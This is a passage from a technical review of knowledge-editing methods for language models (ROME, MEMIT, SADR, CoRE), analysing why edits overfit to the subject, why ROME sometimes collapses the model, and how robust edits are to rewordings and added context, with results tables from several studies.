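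The multi-hop result is more mixed. The new object's probability rose from 0.3% to 41.0%, but the correct answer's also rose, from 5.2% to 18.0%, and the old answer's fell from 12.6% to 3.7%. The edited model therefore makes some use of the new fact, though it more often just names the new object. Zhang and colleagues regard overfitting as a key reason why edited models do badly on such questions. That is plausible, since probability given to "Steve Jobs" can't go to "Reed College", but these figures don't show how much of that probability the correct answer would have received without overfitting.

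MEMIT overfits less than ROME on GPT-J, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that spreading the change over several layers helps. When they ran MEMIT with different numbers of layers, overfitting generally fell as the number rose. But they kept the product of the clamp and the number of layers constant, so the runs with fewer layers also allowed a longer shift, and the two effects can't be separated. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT overfit more than ROME, with a same-subject score of 23.4% compared with 45.6% for ROME and 97.4% for the unedited model.

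### The rerun on newer models

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported EVOKE results for newer models. The next table gives their overfit rates for Qwen3.5-9B, so lower is now better.

| Qwen3.5-9B, overfit rate (%) | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-subject | 6.3 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 91.7 |
| Multi-hop | 5.5 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 66.9 |
| Prefix distraction | 35.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 97.3 |
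| Same-relation | 13.8 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 93.1 |

Paraphrase success was above 98% for all three methods. The same-subject overfit rate rose by 61 percentage points with ROME and 69 with MEMIT, while the same-relation rate rose by less than 5 with either. The fine-tuning column shows that the same-relation test can detect a bad edit. ROME and MEMIT do well on this test because their edits mostly affect the subject, which is also where both methods apply them.

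The prefix-distraction rates overstate the effect of editing. The unedited model already favors the new object on 35.7% of these questions because the prompt has just mentioned it, so editing adds only 7 to 10 percentage points.

The pattern is similar in other model families. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same-subject overfit rate rose from 2.2% to 57.4% with ROME and 72.9% with MEMIT. On Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.4% to 50.9% with ROME and 70.3% with MEMIT. MEMIT does worse than ROME on all three models, which is further evidence that spreading the edit over layers does not generally help.

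The drop in ROME's same-subject overfit rate from 93% on GPT-J to 67% on Qwen3.5-9B is not clear evidence of progress. The two groups used different codebases, and the newer models don't show a steady trend, since Mistral-7B has a lower rate than Qwen3.5-9B. The multi-hop rates apply only to plain text completion. When Ye and colleagues asked these multi-hop questions in chat form, the same edited models answered many of them correctly.

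### Is the value or the key at fault?

EVOKE tests the edited model as a whole, so a bad score doesn't show which step of the edit went wrong. There are three possibilities:

- The key at the last subject token may differ too much from $k_*$, so the edit doesn't take effect where it should. It may also resemble $k_*$ when it shouldn't.
- The edited weights may fail to deliver the target value vector, even when the key is right.
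- The target value vector may itself lead the later layers to the wrong answer.

A simple test would isolate the effect of the value by giving the unedited model a new prompt and inserting $v_*$ directly into the forward pass at the last subject token. No weights change, so neither the key nor the delivery can affect the result. If the model outputs "Steve Jobs" for "When was Microsoft founded?", the value causes the error. If it outputs a year but the edited model doesn't, the weight update causes the error. The update may, for example, have added more than one full shift for this prompt's key.

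The same test can be used when the edited model fails to give the new answer. If inserting $v_*$ directly also fails to produce "Steve Jobs" on "Who established Microsoft?", the value is at fault. If inserting it succeeds, the fault is in the key or in how the edit delivers the value. Neither result would show whether a better vector exists.

This would take little compute, because ROME's search already inserts trial vectors into the edit prompt at every step. A limited literature search found no published measurements of this kind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, do attribute overfitting to the way the search derives $v_*$ rather than to the weight update. Their evidence, from gradients during the search and causal tracing of edited facts, supports this diagnosis but does not test $v_*$ on new questions separately from the weight update.

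For some prompts, no test is needed to trace an error to the value. "Microsoft was founded in the year" shares a key with the edit prompt, so the edited layer outputs the same $v_*$ on both. Inserting the vector by hand would therefore give practically the same result as the edit, and if the edited model answers "Steve Jobs", the error comes from the value. This argument doesn't fully cover prompts such as "The profession of Spike Hughes is", where words before the subject can change the key. But when the edit takes effect on such a prompt, the key is working as intended, so an error probably comes from the value there too.

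The evidence suggests that failures on reworded subjects come from the key instead. Yan and colleagues measured the similarity $k^T C^{-1} k_*$ between keys in Llama-2-7B. This similarity is the numerator of $\alpha$, the multiple that determines how much of the shift a key receives. On a normalized scale, rewording the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally reduced the similarity from 1 to less than 0.4. ROME's success rate was 100% on the edit prompts but 61.0% with reworded subjects.

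They then trained a small adapter, without using the new answers, to move the keys of reworded subjects closer to $k_*$. Success rose to 88.0% on rewordings seen in training, and from 62.6% to 75.5% on unseen ones. In the cases the adapter repaired, $v_*$ must already have been able to produce the new answer. On ordinary paraphrases, success rose only from 63.8% to 66.9%. The remaining failures may be due to the value, or the adapter may not have corrected their keys.

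Keys can also be too similar. Yan and colleagues found that the key for "Michael Jordan" was very similar to the key at the end of a basketball passage that finishes with "Kobe". An edit to Jordan could therefore leak into text about Kobe Bryant, and no relation-specific value would stop the shift from being added there. This differs from same-subject overfitting, where the edit reaches the right subject but the model gives the wrong answer.

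The edited weights may fail to produce the target hidden state, mainly in methods that edit several layers. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts the weight changes to directions that leave protected knowledge alone. After edits to five layers of Llama-3-8B, about 33% of the original distance between the hidden state and the target remained. The edited model therefore runs on a hidden state that the search never tested, so an insertion test for such methods should try both the target and the state that the edited weights produce.

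Closing the gap might not improve the edits. When Chen and colleagues scaled the whole weight update up or down, larger updates improved efficacy and paraphrase success but damaged facts about other subjects more. An update 0.9 times the normal size had the best overall score, even though it delivers even less of the target.

### A collapse that comes from the keys

A single ROME edit can also ruin the whole model, so that it repeats one word or produces nonsense on any prompt, a failure that is easy to confuse with overfitting. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Fall of ROME* using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text badly. Unedited GPT-J had a perplexity of 49 on their test texts. The worst edit raised it to 25,909, while none of 1,000 normal edits raised it above 51.

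Yang and colleagues and, independently, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapse to an inconsistency in ROME's code. The derivation uses the same key throughout, averaged over random prefixes. The code uses this averaged key, $k_*$, in some places and the key from the prompt without a prefix, $k_o$, in others:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

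Multiplying by $k_o$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit still works on the edit prompt. But any other key $k$ now receives the shift multiplied by

$$\alpha(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

This is harmless as long as $k_o$ is similar to $k_*$. The denominator had an average size of 9.60 in normal edits of GPT-2 XL, but 0.04 in the edits that caused a collapse. If the numerator for some unrelated word were 0.096, that word would receive 1% of the shift in a normal edit and 240% in a collapse. Words throughout the text are affected in the same way.

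In almost all the collapse cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. These models represent the first token very differently from later ones, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the first token can't attend to any other. The averaged key comes mostly from subjects that follow a prefix, so it is very different from $k_o$. Llama-2-7B puts a special token at the start of every text, which prevents this problem. It still collapses on 21 of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact, and the pattern in these cases remains unexplained.

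Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse. After this change, the highest perplexity among GPT-J's former collapse cases was 52. Gupta and colleagues made the same change in a version they call r-ROME and tested it on 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J. Efficacy stayed close to 100%, the paraphrase score rose from 96.3% to 99.1%, and the score on facts about other subjects rose from 75.8% to 80.6%. They did not test other questions about the same subject. There is little reason to expect a large improvement on those questions, because r-ROME uses the same search and so produces the same kind of value vector.

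The repaired code also led to the closest thing to a published test of whether the value or the key makes an edit fail. Yang and colleagues found that edits to the former collapse cases no longer broke the model but often had no effect, with an efficacy of 30.6% on GPT-J and 5.2% on GPT-2 XL. The edit now applied to $k_*$, while the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced $k_o$. Putting random text in front of the test prompts raised efficacy to 100% on both models. The weights and $v_*$ had not changed, so the failures on the original prompts came from the key. The added text barely changed efficacy on paraphrases (30.8% before and 32.9% after on GPT-J), so those failures must have another cause.

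## Why the vector ties the new answer to the subject alone

Random damage to the hidden state at "Microsoft" might make a model forget when the company was founded, but it would hardly make the model answer "Steve Jobs". In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu and colleagues attribute this error to a *subject-dominant shortcut*, which they define by

$$P_{\theta^*}(o^*\mid s,r)\approx P_{\theta^*}(o^*\mid s)$$

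Here $\theta^*$ stands for the edited weights. The formula means that, given the subject, the relation hardly changes the probability of the new object.

The right-hand side needs some interpretation, because a language model only gives probabilities for what follows a particular text. It can't sensibly mean the probability of "Steve Jobs" directly after the bare name "Microsoft", since ROME's KL term penalizes changes to exactly that prediction. A better reading is an average over the relations $r'$ that a prompt about the subject might express:

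$$P(o^*\mid s)=\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(o^*\mid s,r')$$

A successful edit gives the new object a probability close to 100% on the edit prompt. The average can be that high only if the new object is almost certain for nearly every relation.

The hypothesis that the vector ties the new answer to the subject alone is false if taken strictly. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied ROME to GPT-J on 1,683 facts in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. The new object's average probability was 99.4% on the edit prompts, 77% on paraphrases and 48.4% on prompts about other relations of the same subject, where the correct answer averaged only 3.3%. The relation therefore still affects the output, but far too little. In one typical error, the edited model gave New York as the color of the Eiffel Tower.

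### What the loss leaves free

The model computes the vector at "Microsoft" before it reads the relation, so the relation can affect the answer only in later layers, mainly through attention at the final token.

Each attention layer has several *heads*, which work in parallel. At the final token, a head computes a *query* $q$ from the hidden state there, which by then reflects the relation. It gives each earlier token $i$ a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up what it takes from each token:

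$$e_i=q^{T}Mh_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i a_i\,N h_i$$

The matrices $M$ and $N$ belong to the head and don't change during the edit. If the edit moves the hidden state at the subject by $\delta$, it changes what the head takes from the subject by $N\delta$ and the subject's score by $q^{T}M\delta$. These expressions leave out the rescaling of hidden states before attention.

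A small change in the subject's attention score can greatly change its share of attention. If the subject has 10% of a head's attention and its score rises by 3, its share becomes $0.1e^3/(0.1e^3+0.9)$, or 69%.

An ideal shift would raise the subject's score for the query that "was founded by" produces and leave it unchanged for the query that "was founded in the year" produces. But the loss depends only on the "was founded by" query. If $M\delta$ points in a direction that both queries share, the subject's score rises on both prompts, and the loss on the edit prompt is just as low. Similarly, the content, $N\delta$, may promote "Steve Jobs" whatever the query is, without raising the loss.

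Some prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", so the hidden state at "Darrieux" can contain information about the relation. ROME makes little use of this information because its edit still adds only multiples of the same shift.

The KL term could in principle help, but Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.0625, which is 1,600 times smaller than the 100 in the ROME paper. This raises the guaranteed limit on changes to the neutral prediction from about 1.6 percentage points to about 63. Some of the overfitting they measured may therefore come from this setting.

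### Two rules that fit the same edit

The same edit fits two rules, "update this relation of the subject" and "whenever the subject appears, say $o^*$". Ye and colleagues trace this to an ambiguity in the method's design. Interpretability research found that the hidden state at the subject matters for recalling facts, so MEMIT replaces that state. But the finding is a statistical description of where recall happens, and it doesn't determine which rule the edit will produce.

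The paper supports this with its EVOKE results, in which MEMIT edits cause far more overfitting on same-subject questions than on same-relation ones. This gap is consistent with MEMIT's design, because the key restricts the edit to the subject and nothing comparable restricts it to the relation.

The ambiguity explains why the coarse rule is possible, but not why the search so often ends up near it. Lowering the learning rate at the same site reduced overfitting, so the site alone doesn't force the coarse rule. The two rules are also extremes, and a 48% probability for the new object on other relations lies somewhere between them.

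An independent test also suggests that the words around the subject have too little influence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to change Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English. When given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited model confidently answered "English". They tested nine editing methods on four datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and report that every method failed on negated prompts.

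They also ran the opposite edit, with "is not English" as the text to install. The edited models still tended to output "English" after both "is not" and "is". The first result is expected, because the search raises the probability of "English" after "is not". The second shows that the vector also promotes the word in a sentence with the opposite meaning. Edited models also did much worse when they had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false, a task where promoting the word "English" doesn't help.

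Liu, Xu and colleagues compare this with adversarial attacks, in which a small, meaningless change to an input produces a chosen output. They hypothesize that the edit merely links "Darrieux" to "English". But negation is a weak test of that hypothesis, because a prompt with "is not" still asks about the same relation, her mother language. Unedited language models can also handle negation badly. The less often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with "French", the stronger the evidence from this result would be.

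### Gradients and causal tracing

Liu and colleagues looked for the shortcut inside the model, first during the search and then after the edit. For the search, they measured how sensitive the loss is to the hidden state at each token $i$ and each layer $\ell$ after the edited one:

$$S(h_{i,\ell})=\big\lVert\nabla_{h_{i,\ell}}\mathcal{L}(v)\big\rVert_2$$

A large value means that a small change to that hidden state would change the loss a lot. Averaged over 100 edits of GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, the values at the first step of the search had two peaks in both models, one at the last token of the subject and one at the last token of the relation. In Qwen2.5-7B, both peaks remained after 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps.

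They interpret the search as able to lower the loss through either the subject or the relation, with the relation remaining available throughout. The gradients are weaker evidence for this than they might seem. In "Microsoft was founded by", the last relation token, "by", is also where the model predicts the answer. The vector at "Microsoft" can affect the answer only through the hidden state at "by", so the loss would be sensitive to that state even if the words "was founded" had no influence. For the same reason, the shortcut must pass through the last relation token, and can only make the computation there depend less on the relation.

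After the edit, Liu and colleagues applied causal tracing to the MLP outputs. The *indirect effect* (IE) of an output is the amount by which restoring it in a noisy run raises the probability of an object $o$:

$$\text{IE}(o,\theta,m)=P_\theta(o\mid p',m)-P_\theta(o\mid p')$$

Here $p'$ is the noisy prompt and $m$ the restored MLP output. The *Ratio of Indirect Effect* (RIE) compares this quantity for the new object in the edited model with the same quantity for the old object in the original model, whose weights are $\theta_o$:

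$$\text{RIE}(m)=\log\frac{\text{IE}(o^*,\theta_{\text{edited}},m)}{\text{IE}(o,\theta_o,m)}$$

A value of 0 means that the MLP output matters as much for the new answer as it did for the old one. The largest value over all layers at each token position, again measured for 100 edits, rose sharply at the last subject token and much less at the last relation token.

They illustrate this with the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject and to the relation in separate runs. The largest indirect effect at the subject rose from about 0.2 to about 0.8. If both figures came from the same layer, the RIE would be $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. At the relation tokens, the effect stayed about the same or fell.

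The RIE shows which positions gained influence relative to where they started. It has several limits as evidence for a shortcut:

- It is a ratio, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 gives the same value as a rise from 0.2 to 0.8. It can't show which position matters more after the edit.
- It compares a very likely answer with a less likely one. After an edit, the new object starts near 100%, so noise can lower its probability much further and a restoration has more to recover. This could raise the RIE considerably even if the model used the subject and relation in the same way as before.
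- ROME puts $v_*$ into the MLP output at the last subject token, and the search chose $v_*$ because it produces the new object. Restoring that output should have a large effect after any successful ROME edit, including one that affects only the intended relation.

The location of the edit may explain why the relation position gained less, but the higher starting probability doesn't. The unedited model already had a large indirect effect at the last subject token, and it gave different answers to questions about different relations. A model can therefore have a large effect at the subject and still depend fully on the relation.

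A more direct test would be to add noise only to the relation tokens and measure how far the new object's probability falls. Under the strict hypothesis it should barely fall, leaving almost nothing for restoration to recover. The small effect at the relation tokens in the Darrieux example is consistent with this, but it could also mean that restoring a single MLP output is not enough to undo the effect of the noise.

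The RIE changes along with the model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues applied their two-phase remedy, the gain at the relation position moved closer to the gain at the subject, and the new object leaked less into other relations.

### How the edited subject draws attention

Wang and colleagues studied the heads that carry information from the subject to the final token. Before testing for overfitting, they used GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. For example, if an edit makes Carl Bosch a citizen of Canada, a model could infer that he was born there, but the edit shouldn't affect his gender. GPT-J preferred the correct answer on 79.7% of the remaining questions about other relations before editing with ROME, and on 11.9% afterward.

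To find where the error arises, researchers saved internal outputs from the edited model and copied them, six layers at a time, into the unedited model as it ran on the same prompt. On prefix-distraction prompts, such as "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in", the whole edit lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.26 points. Copying MLP outputs alone lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74. These effects overlap because the edited MLP block changes the subject's hidden state, and attention in the middle and upper layers then carries that change to the last token. The pattern was similar for questions about other relations.

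This is close to inserting $v_*$ into the unedited model by hand, but it doesn't separate the value from the key, because the copied MLP output already includes whatever multiple of the shift the prompt's key produced.

They then measured *attention drift*, the KL divergence between a head's attention weights at the final token before and after the edit, summed over heads and over the relevant layers. Drift correlated with the probability of the new object at 0.62 on questions about other relations and at 0.49 on prefix distraction. Attention to the last subject token correlated more strongly with the error than attention to the other tokens (0.53 against 0.42 on other relations). They also concluded that a few heads with extreme drift matter more than the total over all heads, but on other relations the two correlations are close (0.53 against 0.50).

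These correlations may arise because some facts need a stronger edit, which would raise both the drift and the new object's probability elsewhere. To test the role of attention directly, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on the test prompts but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the new object's probability by 89.6% on other relations and by 54.0% on prefix distraction. Replacing only each head's attention score from the final token to the subject's last token had nearly the same effect.

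On questions about other relations, the correct answer became more than eight times as probable. The edit therefore can't have erased most of what the model knew about the subject, at least on the prompts in this test.

The intervention still needs a control. If the same replacement also removed "New York" from the edit prompt, it would mainly show that the new answer reaches the final token through attention to the subject, which is true of any edit at that token. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) shows why this matters by splitting the log-probability of the new object into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP blocks, before and after successful edits of GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most of the increase after ROME and MEMIT edits, but also after fine-tuning and after in-context editing, which puts the new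 fact into the prompt and changes no weights.

On Llama-2-7B, at least, in-context editing didn't have the same side effects. It scored 0.86 for leaving the subject's other relations intact, compared with 0.53 for ROME. A large contribution from attention is therefore normal for a new fact and does not by itself indicate a shortcut. Evidence for a shortcut has to come from attention to the subject on questions where the new fact is irrelevant.

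### Edits without the extra attention

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the search needs to raise attention. In 100 ROME edits of GPT-2 XL, they blocked the gradient through the attention weights, so the search optimized only what the heads take from the subject. In roughly half the edits, the new object still reached a probability above 95%, while in many of the others it stayed very low.

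For the easy half, blocking the gradient left efficacy at 100% and lowered the paraphrase score from 100% to 91.0%. The share of prefix-distraction questions on which the model preferred the correct answer rose from 16.0% to 40.3%; it had been 56.0% before editing. For the hard half, that share rose from 9.0% to 37.7%, but efficacy fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Facts that were harder to install this way tended to show more attention drift under ordinary ROME (correlation 0.75).

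The search therefore uses attention as a shortcut in many edits that could have succeeded without it, but in others it has no easy alternative. Blocking the gradient doesn't keep attention fixed, because a vector optimized for its content can still change the attention scores. Wang and colleagues reported only prefix distraction for this test, so it is unclear how much blocking the gradient would help on the subject's other relations.

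Their remedy, *Selective Attention Drift Restriction* (SADR), adds a penalty to ROME's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SADR}(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{l}\sum_{h\in H_l}D_{KL}\big(W_{l,h}\,\big\|\,W^{z}_{l,h}\big)$$

$W_{l,h}$ is the attention of head $h$ in layer $l$ from the final token of the $j$-th prefixed edit prompt in the unedited model, and $W^z_{l,h}$ is the same attention with the trial vector in place. $H_l$ contains only the heads that, with the trial vector, attend to the last subject token more than any head in that layer did in the unedited model. Restricting only these heads worked better than restricting all heads, since some change in attention is harmless.

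The next table gives the results for ROME, in per cent. As on EVOKE, a higher same-subject score means less overfitting. The last column shows the new object's average probability on paraphrases.

| Model | Same-subject score: unedited / ROME / with SADR | Share of the loss recovered | Paraphrase probability: ROME / with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 85.7 / 19.3 / 29.9 | 16 | 51.8 / 40.6 |
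| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7 / 11.9 / 27.8 | 23 | 76.9 / 53.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.7 / 29.4 / 47.7 | 29 | 64.1 / 47.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.9 / 34.9 / 56.3 | 36 | 64.2 / 53.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 83.8 / 15.1 / 34.9 | 29 | 74.7 / 59.1 |

SADR recovers between a sixth and about a third of what ROME loses on other relations. It does better on prefix distraction, where it recovers 60% of the loss on GPT-J. The edits still succeed, and on GPT-J the new object's probability on the edit prompt falls only from 99.4% to 99.3%.

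The drawback appears on paraphrases. The usual paraphrase score, which is lenient, falls by only about one to three points, a drop Wang and colleagues consider minimal, but the new object's probability on paraphrases falls by 11 to 23 points. Even so, when they varied ROME's learning rate, number of steps and KL weight on 500 edits of GPT-J, no setting gave as good a balance between installing the fact and leaving other answers unchanged. They tried KL weights only up to 5, far below the 100 used in the ROME paper.

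SADR helps much less on other relations than replacing the attention weights did. One likely reason is that the replacement corrects attention on the test question itself, while SADR restricts it only on the edit prompt. The vector can therefore still draw too much attention when the query comes from another relation. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. This may contribute, but their replacement test makes it less likely to be the main cause.

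### Does the shortcut cause the overfitting?

There is a risk of circularity here. If the shortcut is just the formula $P(o^*\mid s,r)\approx P(o^*\mid s)$, then it describes a model that gives the new object whatever the relation is. That is already what the same-subject test measures, so the formula can't explain the result. To be a cause, the shortcut has to be something inside the model. The argument then needs four premises:

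1. The loss rewards the new object on the edit prompt and does not reward dependence on the relation.
2. The search therefore produces vectors that promote the new object partly by means that don't need the relation, such as drawing attention to the subject.
3. The same means take effect when the prompt is about another relation.
4. On those prompts, they are what makes the new object beat the correct answer.

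The premise about the loss follows from the loss formula. A strong KL term would complicate the premise slightly, but no version of the term compares one relation with another.

The best evidence for the claim about what the search produces is that edits can succeed with less attention to the subject. SADR edits fit the edit prompt as well as ordinary edits do, which means much of the extra attention in ordinary edits is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues' tracing adds little evidence for this claim, because its main result would also hold for an edit with no shortcut.

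Replacing the attention weights on the prompts that went wrong removed most of the error, which supports the last two premises together. Without the same test on the edit prompt, however, the replacement may simply block the edit everywhere. In that case, the error would still travel through attention to the subject, but a better vector could not avoid that route.

Attention scores are probably only part of the mechanism. In the blocked-gradient test, even the easy edits still scored well below the unedited model on prefix distraction. The information the heads take from the subject probably also promotes the new object, regardless of the query. Published work has measured this effect far less directly than it has measured the attention scores.

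The size of the experiments is a smaller concern. The gradient maps, the RIE and the blocked-gradient test each use 100 edits, which is enough to detect a large average difference between two token positions but too few to estimate how many individual edits use the shortcut. The averages don't measure that either. The replacement test used only GPT-J. The behavioural results cover more, with five models and 1,683 edits.

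This kind of error can also occur without a search for $v_*$. MEND trains a separate network to predict weight changes and never optimizes a target value vector, yet GPT-J had a same-subject score of only 24.5% after MEND edits. Adding the attention penalty to MEND's training raised the score to 39.7%. Like ROME, MEND can make an edit succeed without making the answer depend enough on the relation.

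## Whether the edit carries over to other wordings, contexts and multi-step questions

Rewordings of the edit prompt are a weak test of the target value vector, because even a badly overfitted edit produces the right answer to them. Distracting text before the prompt is a harder test, because the vector's effect on the answer competes with the effect of the added words. Questions that build on the new fact are harder still, because the later layers have to retrieve another fact using the new one.

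### Rewordings

Overfitting can raise a paraphrase score. For the edit to work on "Who established Microsoft?", the key at the edited layer must be close to $k_*$, and the later layers must then extract "Steve Jobs" from the value vector with a query that differs somewhat from the one used when the vector was optimized. A vector that promotes the name for any query makes this more reliable than a vector specific to founders does. The drop in paraphrase probability under SADR is consistent with this explanation.

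The usual paraphrase score is also lenient, because an edit can pass by making "Bill Gates" very unlikely even if a third answer is still the most likely. Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT passed 99.4% of paraphrases on Llama-3.1-8B by this measure.

Some evaluations are also lenient because they use *teacher forcing*, in which the evaluator supplies the correct answer's tokens one by one and checks whether the model predicts the next one. Suppose the correct answer is "Steve Jobs" but an edited model would begin with "Bill". Teacher forcing replaces "Bill" with "Steve", after which "Jobs" is easy to predict, so the model gets half the tokens right although it would not have written the name itself. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that errors can't build up under teacher forcing, so the procedure overstates how well a model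 generates text. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), switching to free generation lowered every editing method's score, and the weaker methods lost more.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, let the edited model write up to 50 tokens and counted a success only if the text contained the new object and never the old one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 90.9% on the edit prompts and 73.2% on paraphrases. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 86.5% and 72.3%. The stricter scoring is probably not the only reason these rates are far below 99.4%, because Ye and colleagues tested one edit at a time, while 1,000 edits can interfere with each other.

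The strict criterion also misclassifies some outputs. One edited model wrote that Jalil Lespert's mother tongue is Dutch and that he also has a good understanding of French. This counts as a failure because French was the old answer, even though the two statements are compatible. Another model answered that people in Colombia understand English, then added that the official language is Spanish, which looks more like a real return to the old answer. A text that only repeats the new object would pass, so Park, Choi and colleagues measure repetition separately.

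### Text before the prompt

Text before "Microsoft was founded by" can weaken an edit by changing the key at "Microsoft" or by giving the final token other words to attend to, some of which may make the old answer more likely.

According to Park, Choi and colleagues, MEMIT's random prefixes start with a common word such as "The" or "Because" and have little influence on the fact being edited. The optimization therefore never tests the vector against text that favours the old answer. Their benchmark, CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), deliberately tests edits against such text. For each of 21,782 facts from CounterFact, they collected the entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old object and the new object. From the ten rarest in each group, they kept the five most similar to the subject or object they were linked to, and had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words around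 each one.

For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence is about Magic Johnson and point guards, and another is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. Neither sentence names Jordan, basketball or soccer, but a second set of sentences names the subject or one of the objects.

MEMIT's success rate on Llama-3 fell from 90.9% without context to 72.7% when sentences related to the old object preceded the prompt. When GPT-4o mini wrote the sentences around common linked words instead of rare ones, the success rate was 88.0%. With only the rare word before the prompt, it was 73.2%, about the same as with the full sentence. The drop therefore comes mainly from words closely associated with the old answer, and much less from having other text before the prompt.

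The size of the drop depends partly on how the texts are scored. After a sentence about FIBA, a text about Jordan may well mention basketball within 50 tokens, even if it first says that he plays soccer. In a separate test, Park, Choi and colleagues scored only the first ten tokens, and MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% after the same kind of sentence, compared with 92.4% after random sentences. If both tests used the same edits, at least 14% of the texts gave the new object within ten tokens and mentioned the old one later. This means that the vector usually produces the new answer at first but fails to keep the old one out of the later text, which is still a problem for anyone who uses the model.

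### Penalizing variation across contexts

Their remedy, CoRE (Context Robust Editing), changes MEMIT's search in two ways. It replaces the usual prefixes with 15 sentences, five written around each of the subject, the old object and the new object. It also adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}=\frac{\lambda}{|S|\,D}\sum_{\ell\in S}\;\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\big\rVert^2$$

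Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ when prefix $i$ comes before the edit prompt, $S$ is a set of layers, $D$ is the width of the hidden state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum over pairs is a measure of variance, because for $N$ prefixes with mean state $\bar h$

$$\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2=N\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2$$

For the one-dimensional states 1, 2 and 6, the pairs give $1+25+16=42$, and the squared distances from the mean of 3 give $3\times(4+1+9)=42$.

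The penalty is used because ordinary MEMIT edits increase these differences. At the last subject token, the hidden states for different contexts were further apart after editing than before, especially in the later layers. The average loss can be low despite this variation, so the penalty raises the loss as the variation grows.

The next table shows the success rates, in per cent, under the strict 50-token criterion.

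| Prompt | Llama-3-8B: MEMIT / CoRE | Mistral-7B: MEMIT / CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt alone | 90.9 / 92.4 | 86.5 / 88.3 |
| After a sentence naming the subject | 86.4 / 89.0 | 80.1 / 83.5 |
| After a sentence naming the old object | 46.4 / 55.4 | 50.5 / 63.0 |
| After a sentence naming the new object | 93.6 / 95.1 | 84.0 / 88.9 |
| After a sentence related to the subject | 82.2 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 83.8 |
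| After a sentence related to the old object | 72.7 / 83.1 | 71.0 / 79.8 |
| After a sentence related to the new object | 88.0 / 93.2 | 81.6 / 87.1 |
| Paraphrase, no context | 73.2 / 79.7 | 72.3 / 77.1 |

CoRE recovers more than half of the performance MEMIT loses to sentences related to the old object, and it also helps with paraphrases. On Llama-3, CoRE's new prefixes account for 7.4 of the 10.4 points gained on those sentences, and its penalty accounts for the other 3.0. On Mistral, the penalty contributes more than the prefixes (5.6 of 8.8 points). Adding more random prefixes hardly helped ROME, so the prefixes' content seems to matter more than their number.

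Attention explains little of CoRE's gain over MEMIT. Park, Choi and colleagues counted how often the final token gave the related word more attention than any other word in the context. For words related to the old object, this happened in 61.8% of contexts before editing, 59.1% after MEMIT and 57.8% after CoRE. The 1.3-point difference between the two methods is small next to their ten-point difference in success.

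The effect of the context also depends on who appears to have written it. When Park, Choi and colleagues placed the sentences related to the old object in the user's turn of a chat, MEMIT's ten-token success rate fell from 86.5% to 73.9% and CoRE's from 93.8% to 84.9%. They speculate that training on user preferences makes models give too much weight to what users write.

Robustness to context is not evidence against overfitting and may even accompany it, because a vector that draws more attention to the subject should be less affected by the surrounding text. EMMET, another method for editing many facts at once, was the least affected by context on Llama-3, with a success rate of 90.5% after sentences related to the old object. But it also badly damaged the model, lowering its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from 63.9% to 21.0%. CoRE avoids damage on that scale. Its score on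 questions about other subjects is practically the same as MEMIT's (34.8% and 34.7% on Llama-3, down from 48.1% before editing). The experiments don't include questions about other relations of the same subject, so they can't show whether CoRE makes the vector more specific to the relation or just stronger. The formula gives no reason to expect more specificity, because the penalty compares only versions of the same edit prompt.

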